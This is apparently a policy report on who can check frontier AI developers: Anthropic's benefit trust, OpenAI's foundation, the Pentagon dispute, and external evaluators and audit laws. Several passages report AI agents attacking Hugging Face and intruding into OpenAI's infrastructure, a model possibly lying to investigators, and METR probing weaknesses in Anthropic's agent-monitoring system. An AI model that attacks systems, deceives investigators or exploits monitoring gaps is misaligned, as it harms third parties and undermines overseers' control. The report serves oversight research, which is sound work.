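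Founder control of this sort is common, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is unusual. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents it as an addition to the PBC form, meant to commit the company to safety while letting investors profit. PBC law tells directors what to consider but leaves ordinary shareholders to choose them, whereas the trust has people with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of the directors.

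Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a Pentagon deal had biased a risk assessment could advise the board and eventually help replace directors, but could not order a test or stop a release.

Even the trust's board majority depends on it filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but only three of its choices were in place, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Investors had elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The trust's choices therefore lacked a majority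 of the votes, and the charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a three-to-three tie.

### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that the company had kept the details private and had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. The article described investors' power to end the trust by a supermajority as the key difference between the two.

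The company's charter did not contain the override. As loops explained, the charter allowed the trust's special share to convert into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so the rule for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished in early October. A separate voting agreement, which might have limited whom the trust could appoint, was also unpublished then.

The power to overrule the trust appears to have moved from outside investors to insiders with the listing. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) is consistent with this, having reported earlier that the employees' class would supply tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud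 services to the Pentagon, hold mainly nonvoting stock. An investor that wanted Anthropic to be friendlier to the military would have to persuade the founders.

Whether control by insiders is safer depends on their motives. The founders refused in the dispute with the Pentagon, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A 1% fall in the share price therefore costs each of them about $200 million on paper, which equals the ceiling of the 2025 Pentagon agreement. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and the same fall would cost each of them about $40 million on the 20% they keep.

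Employees could support or oppose a company's safety judgments. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board, which then answered only to a nonprofit, fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors behind the firing soon left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The employees had no formal vote, yet they defeated a board acting within its legal powers. Anthropic's employees can now vote on some matters and can also threaten to quit. They might use both powers to defend the company's safety commitments, but many of them own stock that could lose value in a dispute with Washington.

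### The trustees and the risk reports

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. The other two have national-security backgrounds. Richard Fontaine, who once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose published donors have included large defense contractors. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security and has done many studies for the Pentagon.

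Half the trustees therefore know the military customer well, which has the same advantages and drawbacks as Paul Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's safety committee. The rule that trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic doesn't cover ties to the Pentagon or its suppliers. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

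Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic (2026) wrote when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January. The company therefore has some say in who chooses its directors. Turnover has been fast. Two founding trustees left in January, and by October Cuéllar was no longer on Fortune's list of trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who annoyed the others or the company could soon be gone.

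Under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust has only a small part in risk assessments. A release needs its approval only when the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the risk. That requirement could help against defense-revenue bias, because a developer hoping for a military contract would find it convenient to argue that the Pentagon can buy the same thing elsewhere. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the listing, says the trust can also ask for an external review of a Risk Report. If so, that may be its most practical power over a biased assessment, since trustees could use it without removing anyone from the board.

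The charter that loops examined also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Handing a model over to an armed force might require notice, but selling access through a cloud service, which is how most customers use Claude, probably would not.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, so on paper it has more control than Anthropic's trust. The foundation also has a large financial interest in the business, unlike Anthropic's trust. OpenAI has said that the foundation will spend money from the company on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health programs, disease research and work to make society more resilient to AI.

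Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, writing for Bloomberg Government, call Anthropic a "socially oriented" company because its business is supposed to carry out its mission, while OpenAI's business now mainly earns income that a charity can spend. They argue that this difference makes a controversial defense contract harder for Anthropic to justify, since the contract must fit the mission of safe AI.

The foundation's authority rests largely on the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and those agreements might change. A critic told Fortune in June that OpenAI could ask the states to loosen the terms if its structure hindered a stock offering at a good price.

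### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign without exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government ended the relationship, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The designation could have forced every company that does business with the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products, depending on how officials interpreted it. The State Department and the Treasury also said they would stop using the products.

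Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

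The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. But a developer that discovers a danger after release would need that ability to add a safeguard or withdraw the model. If the ruling survives, any developer that sells to the armed forces may worry that keeping such control over a military version will count against it.

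### Did the trust or the founders refuse?

The refusal shows that a frontier developer can turn down a military customer at great cost. But there is little evidence that a trust or PBC status helped cause the refusal, so it only weakly supports the case for them.

Anthropic's trust had not yet chosen a majority of the directors when the company broke with the Pentagon. It appointed Narasimhan about six weeks later, on April 14, 2026. Before that, according to loops's description of the seats, the trust had chosen at most three directors (Hastings, Liddell and Kreps), and the other three were the two Amodeis and Razavi. The trust therefore could not have outvoted the founders and the investors' director in February. The trustees may have given advice in private, but no public record shows that they shaped the decision.

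The founders' views explain the refusal more simply. They left OpenAI in 2021 to build AI they considered safer, two years before the trust existed. In *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026), an investor recalled a 2023 dinner at which Dario Amodei became visibly agitated while talking about the dangers of AI. Amodei also led the refusal in public and explained it to employees in a long memo.

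PBC status can't explain the difference between the two companies, because OpenAI was also a PBC when it signed. A company also doesn't need that status to give up military work. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, yet after thousands of employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage.

Eldar and Ørberg still think the structure played a part. They note that Anthropic's shareholders never used their power to amend the trust, and infer that the power is meant for extreme circumstances, not ordinary business. But the investors may have been unable to agree. Mathews spoke to six of them and found them divided. Jacques Tohme, of Amerocap, "did not agree" with the company's position, while Patrick Hable, of 3 Comma Capital, thought losing the contract would be a "net positive" because of the support Anthropic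 had gained. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. With about 270 investors holding such different views, it would have been hard to assemble a supermajority against the founders.

PBC status may have helped by making it harder for an unhappy investor to sue. A conventional board would also have had a good defense at first, since the contract was small and the company could argue that its reputation was worth more. The legal protection would have mattered more as the losses spread to other customers. No investor is known to have sued over the refusal, so nobody can tell how much protection the directors needed.

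The episode is also only indirect evidence about risk assessments, because the dispute was over terms of use. Anthropic came closest to a safety finding when it argued that current models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but that judgment about risk agreed with what the founders already wanted to do. A harder test would be a safety finding that embarrassed the company in front of a customer it hoped to keep.

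### How PBCs and foundation-owned companies behave

Researchers have not yet shown that PBC status changes what large companies do. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most too vague to have legal force. They also found that the form leaves control with shareholders, much as in an ordinary company. Anthropic's stated purpose is also vague, since a director could honestly describe either selling or refusing to sell to the Pentagon as responsible development.

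Even the simplest obligation of a benefit corporation, publishing an annual report, has proved hard to enforce. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than 10% of benefit corporations in states that require a public report had produced one. Most of the corporations were small private firms with few resources, so a listed company with Anthropic's lawyers would surely file more reliably. But the low figure suggests that few outsiders were checking.

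Better data exist on older constituency statutes, which allow directors of ordinary companies to consider employees, customers and communities. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined more than 100 private equity buyouts, worth over $400 billion in total, of public companies in states with these laws. The directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders, and often payments or jobs for executives and themselves. They almost never obtained meaningful protection for anyone else. The finding doesn't transfer directly to PBCs, because PBC law requires directors to consider people other than shareholders. But that duty is so hard to enforce that the difference may be small in practice.

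Foundation ownership has a longer record, mostly in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies. Eldar and Ørberg compare OpenAI's new structure to the foundations behind Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and IKEA. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies with such owners replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. This is encouraging for a developer that might have to give up a contract now to avoid a disaster later. But the study did not measure whether these companies were more cautious about harming outsiders, which patience does not guarantee.

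A foundation can overrule a company's board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drugmaker's shares but controls about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the foundation pushed for a faster overhaul of the board, the chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The foundation had the power that an AI developer's overseers would need, but it used that power to protect the business, because it wanted the company to respond more quickly to changes in the American market for obesity drugs.

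In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies owned by foundations tended to make higher profits when the foundation and company were more separate, as measured partly by whether the same people sat on both boards. They suggested that distance makes a foundation's board judge the company by its results, as an outside owner would. In September 2026, all but one of the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sat on the company's board. Separating the boards would make the foundation more independent of management, as critics want, but if the Danish pattern holds, it might also make the foundation care more about income.

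### What a trust could do about a biased assessment

Defenders of Anthropic's trust can fairly point out that no other frontier developer lets people without a financial stake elect most of its directors. This power doesn't expire, and public investors can't vote it away alone. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes the company's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. This also means that a fund that wants defense revenue can't easily remove a director who supports an expensive safety test.

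Critics reply that the power is remote from the decisions where bias enters. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. In *Berkeley Law professor*, another commentary on the filing, Gadinis (2026) argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

If the bidding developer had a trust like Anthropic's, the trustees would probably never hear about the canceled trial of military uplift. The company could send them the same reports on military bids and rejected tests that a board safety committee would need, and let them order an outside review when a rejected test was relevant to a bid. If the company published the trust agreement, outsiders could check whether the trustees had these rights and who could take them away. The trustees would still need someone else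 to carry out the review, because four people working part-time can't test a frontier model themselves.

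## Can external evaluators bind a developer?

A board committee or trust that wants a second opinion on a risk assessment can ask an external evaluator, a person or group outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Several organizations already do this work for frontier developers, but as of December 2026 none of them can stop a release.

### A scale of authority

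An external evaluator can bind a developer only if the developer must correct the problems the evaluator finds or can't release a model without the evaluator's approval. Under any other arrangement, the developer still decides what to do about a finding. Private advice leads to changes only if executives choose to act on it. Publishing the findings lets customers, journalists and officials press for a change. A law can require an audit, so that a developer can't avoid examination by inviting nobody. It can also require the developer to correct any problems found, though a milder version would let the developer explain publicly why it won't.

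| Authority | After a bad finding | Closest arrangement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Executives may ignore it | Tests that a developer commissions and keeps to itself |
| Published findings | Outsiders can press the developer to act | Voluntary evaluations with a public report |
| Required audit | The developer can't avoid the examination but keeps control of the release | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028; the EU's Code of Practice, for companies that signed it |
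| Required response | The developer must correct the problem or explain itself | None for evaluators, though EU regulators can order a correction |
| Veto | The model stays unreleased | None for evaluators, though EU regulators can take a model off the market |

### Testing through an interface

Most external evaluation is voluntary. Shortly before a release, the developer lets an outside team send prompts to the model through an interface and read its answers. The developer decides when to do this. As Charnock and colleagues point out, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for external tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, likewise says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to support their own teams' work. A developer with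 a military bid pending could skip an external test of military uplift without breaking any of these commitments.

Outside evaluators also have limited access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get only "black-box" access, which lets them read a model's answers but not examine its internals, and that they get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Grey-box" access shows evaluators some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, while "white-box" access shows them everything and lets them retrain the model. Each increase in access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

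An evaluator who can't turn off a model's safety training may not be able to tell whether the model is unable to plan an ambush or just trained to refuse. This matters especially for military customers, because the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version that rarely refuses. An evaluator who tested only the public version could seriously underestimate the abilities of the model such a customer would get.

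Some evaluators have found ways around these limits. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, requests versions without safety filters and states in its public report when its access was inadequate. It also keeps some of its test questions private to check whether a model has merely learned the others. Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot that protects test questions by technical means. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three of the company's researchers, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies. The same protection would also suit tests of military planning, since an armed force would be unlikely to want a supplier to read its scenarios.

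### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works through an interface can measure what a model does but can't find out which tests the developer dropped, because that evidence is in documents and employees' memories. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually by working in its offices.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. According to METR, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The staff member found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, at least one of which would have been very hard to spot without inside knowledge. Anthropic fixed one problem in less than 24 hours. But as Charnock and colleagues observe, METR's public report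 describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused. The pilot was also a one-off, and its single evaluator covered a small part of the company's internal use of AI.

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill data gaps they had noted in their draft reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the conditions of the visit.

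OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had added. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. They also did not cover the agents' earlier misconduct in training or their later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

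The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search the company's infrastructure data themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The three investigators could not read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. METR did not catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

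METR took no payment for the work, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its independence was also limited because OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR reported that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. In a footnote, METR said it worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that this worry affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

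That footnote is some of the best available evidence on voluntary evaluation. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it, because it needs the developer's permission to evaluate anything. METR had every reason to be candid, and it was, but it still had to consider whether it would be invited back.

### What the chief executives have promised

Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded assessments. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them and offered an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk staff. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

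Amodei's terms would let Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. These terms improve on OpenAI's right to redact almost anything. Details of a defense contract could still fall into several of these categories. For example, if an evaluator discovered that executives canceled a test a week before a military bid, it might be unable to publish the part about the bid. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, which would at least warn readers that something important was missing.

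Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start with three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. The list doesn't include military uplift or contracts. But they present it as a minimum, so a developer could agree to add the two records that matter most here: its pending military bids and the tests its safety staff proposed but never ran.

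The paper also sets out what could happen when a developer disputes or ignores a serious finding. Without a formal procedure, the evaluator can only report to the company and hope it acts. A better arrangement makes one senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, answerable for the response. Because that person may have reasons to play down an awkward result, the evaluator could take an unresolved concern to the board or another oversight body. This helps only if that body is independent and can compel action. In exceptional cases, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body with power to investigate or demand a correction.

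Charnock and colleagues recommend adopting the internal steps now and adding the government route as embedded assessments mature. They concede that developers may be less willing to volunteer if evaluators can report them to the authorities. Choosing which government body should receive a finding on military uplift would be delicate, because another part of the same government may be the developer's customer.

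Evaluators with desks in a developer's offices resemble the resident inspectors in other industries mostly in being on site, because a developer can end a voluntary assessment and carry on as before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners are permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so a plant that sends its inspector home has to stop work.

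### Who counts as independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the property they are testing. They must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment can't depend on the results.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and it discloses in every public report whether it received funding. It chooses its methods and controls its conclusions. Developers see each report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove an unfavorable result. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions.

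AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. A developer that finds the terms too strict can decline them or look for a more lenient evaluator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system in which auditors would examine the whole company, including its governance and internal use of AI as well as the models it sells. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organization launched in January 2026 to promote such audits. Four assurance levels would show how far a reader can rely on an audit's result. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, involves more confidential information and less reliance on what the company reports. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but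 nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

Under the proposed rules, a lead auditor could hold no direct equity in the developer. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because so many AI experts own stock in frontier developers that a complete ban might leave too few auditors. An audit firm would avoid depending on one client for a large part of its revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect AI might need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers to audit. People who moved between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

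Another proposal is that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This rule is particularly useful against defense-revenue bias because a company that refused to show its file on a canceled trial of military uplift could not expect a clean report. However, national security secrecy might count as adequate justification, so classified work would require an auditor with a security clearance.

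These rules are designed to detect ties between the evaluator and the developer, and none appears to address an evaluator's own income from the armed forces. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $10 million a year, including $6 million from testing software for the Pentagon and $500,000 from auditing a frontier developer. The firm's staff own no shares in the developer, and the developer provides only 5% of the firm's revenue, so the firm would meet the limits on equity and client revenue. But like the developer, it would have a financial reason to avoid annoying the Pentagon.

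AEF-1's duty to disclose potential conflicts might cover an evaluator's defense income, if the evaluator considered that income a conflict. The concern is practical because Brundage and colleagues list accounting firms among possible auditors, and several of the largest accounting firms also audit or advise parts of the US military. A simple amendment would apply the same conflict rules to the developer's major customers as to the developer. An evaluator assessing military uplift would disclose what it earns from armed forces and defense contractors, and a lead auditor would come from an organization that earns little or nothing from them. This would make it harder to use the expertise the work needs, because people who understand weapons planning have usually learned it from the military.

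### Illinois's audit law

The rules described so far apply only if a developer and an evaluator accept them. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already required frontier developers to publish safety information. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' laws very similar apart from the audits. Cooley, another law firm, describes the audits in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as a shift away from relying on what companies report about themselves.

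The audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI earn many times that amount. The requirement may also cover a smaller developer with a rich parent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* defined a company's affiliates to include any person that controls it. California's law adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, and if the final Illinois law does the same, xAI's total would include SpaceX's revenue.

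Illinois's AI safety law takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, a covered developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the main duties. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and update it annually. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, external evaluations and the company's own use of its models. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law also sets rules on auditor access and record-keeping.

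According to Carahsoft, a technology reseller that summarizes the law for government customers, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. This excludes shareholders, but it can hardly rule out the audit fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor. An auditor may therefore still hope to be rehired the next year. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them.

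Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its average pace for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 36 minutes. A published finding that the company broke its own safety rules would probably worry its executives more than the fine.

SB 315's auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The statute calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The hypothetical bidding developer would do well in such an audit if it ran the tests its framework promised. Canceling the trial of military uplift would not be a violation, because the framework never mentioned such a trial. The state laws also exclude lawful federal activity, so the trial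 is even less likely to come up.

A promise to use outside testers "as appropriate" also gives an auditor little to check. The law might even encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, since a company that commits to less has fewer ways to fail an audit.

An auditor under SB 315 can't block a model's release but can report a violation, and the attorney general can then sue. Because audits are annual and developers release several models a year, a finding may concern a model the developer has already replaced. The bill is still a considerable advance over voluntary evaluation, because from 2028 a large developer can't avoid scrutiny by withdrawing its invitation to an evaluator. AVERI endorsed the bill, according to MINT Lab.

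### The EU's external evaluations

The European Union requires an outsider to test the model itself. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

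Developers that accept the safety chapter must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own tests. A developer needs no external evaluator if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the required assessment. It is also excused if it searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days for this search. A developer that finds no one must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

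A biased developer could use either exception. The first depends on the developer's own comparison. The second would be easy to satisfy for military uplift, because few people are qualified to measure it.

The terms of the duty are also unsettled. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They suggest that the lowest acceptable level would be black-box testing with minimal information, which might suit a minor update, and that white-box access would suit a model with a large jump in ability. How independent and well qualified evaluators need to be was still open in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question.

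The Commission has much stronger powers than any evaluator. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's prior-year worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on its 2026 revenue, Anthropic could face a fine of more than $1 billion, several hundred times the maximum fine for one violation in Illinois.

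An external evaluator's warning that a developer ignored could therefore matter a great deal if it reached the Commission and the Commission agreed with it, because the Commission has the binding authority that the evaluator lacks. That authority may be of little use for military uplift, however. The Code requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Conventional weapons aren't on the list, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

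### Should an evaluator have a veto?

A veto would prevent the bidding developer's executives from deciding that a $200 million contract mattered more than an evaluator's objection. The first argument against giving evaluators that power is that there are so few of them. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they had to rely on one of the models they were investigating. Testing for military uplift requires people who understand both frontier models and military operations, preferably with security clearances. Funding is also short. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such work unpredictable and insufficient.

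Supporters of stronger evaluation reply that demand will attract more evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect the number to rise as embedded assessments become more common, and SB 315 gives prospective auditors until 2028 to prepare. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists from other organizations, but they also warn that fast growth could lower standards and turn audits into a checkbox exercise. The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to limit a veto to a few releases a year, such as the first model to cross a serious threshold, but not to abandon the veto altogether.

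Delay is a more direct drawback. A thorough evaluation can take more than 20 business days, and evaluators now often get less than a week. A developer may lose customers to rivals while it waits. The wait can also hurt others, since a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to people who repair them. Evaluators could shorten the wait by testing intermediate versions during training, leaving only the final checks for the end. A law could also allow the release to go ahead after a deadline unless the evaluator has objected in writing. Light scrutiny causes delays too, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack, when it said it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

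Critics also fear capture, in which an overseer comes to share the interests of the company it oversees. A developer would have far more reason to court an evaluator who could block a release than one who could only write a report. Working side by side for months adds to the risk. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues who are not embedded with the developer review their findings. METR's footnote suggests a different answer, a legal right of entry, which would relieve the pressure voluntary evaluators already feel to stay welcome. A veto alone would not relieve that pressure if the developer could replace the evaluator afterward.

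Liability may be the hardest practical objection. A developer could sue an evaluator who wrongly blocked a harmless model, and victims could sue one who approved a dangerous model. The developer might also use the approval as a defense in court. Brundage and colleagues favor legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible.

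The EU has tried something close to a private veto for medical devices. Manufacturers of riskier devices, such as implants, can't sell them there without a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that the manufacturer pays. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the quality system of the French firm PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Stricter rules took effect that year, but there were too few notified bodies to process the applications, so in 2023 the EU extended the compliance deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

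Nearly every objection to a veto proved true in that system, but the EU kept it. Testers of an implant, however, can check its contents against a specification. Nobody has agreed on how to measure a model's contribution to planning an attack or how much would be too much, so an evaluator with a veto over military uplift would have to invent the standard while applying it.

That would also give a private body a decision that may not belong to it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society should decide which risks to accept, and their argument applies as much to evaluators as to developers.

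A temporary hold would fit that principle better than a permanent veto. The evaluator could object in writing and delay a release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the developer corrected the problem or a public authority decided whether to allow the release. An evaluator embedded at the bidding developer, with a right to see rejected test proposals and pending bids, could use the hold to insist on the canceled trial. Thirty days might not be enough for a trial that takes months, but executives would have to defend the cancellation to someone who doesn't work for them. If the law still let executives choose the evaluator, they would also have a strong reason to pick one unlikely to object.

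## Are assessors more truthful when the company does not choose or pay them?

The best evidence comes from a two-year randomized experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped some factories from choosing their own auditors and let others continue to do so. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They knew of no earlier reform, in any market, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

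### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

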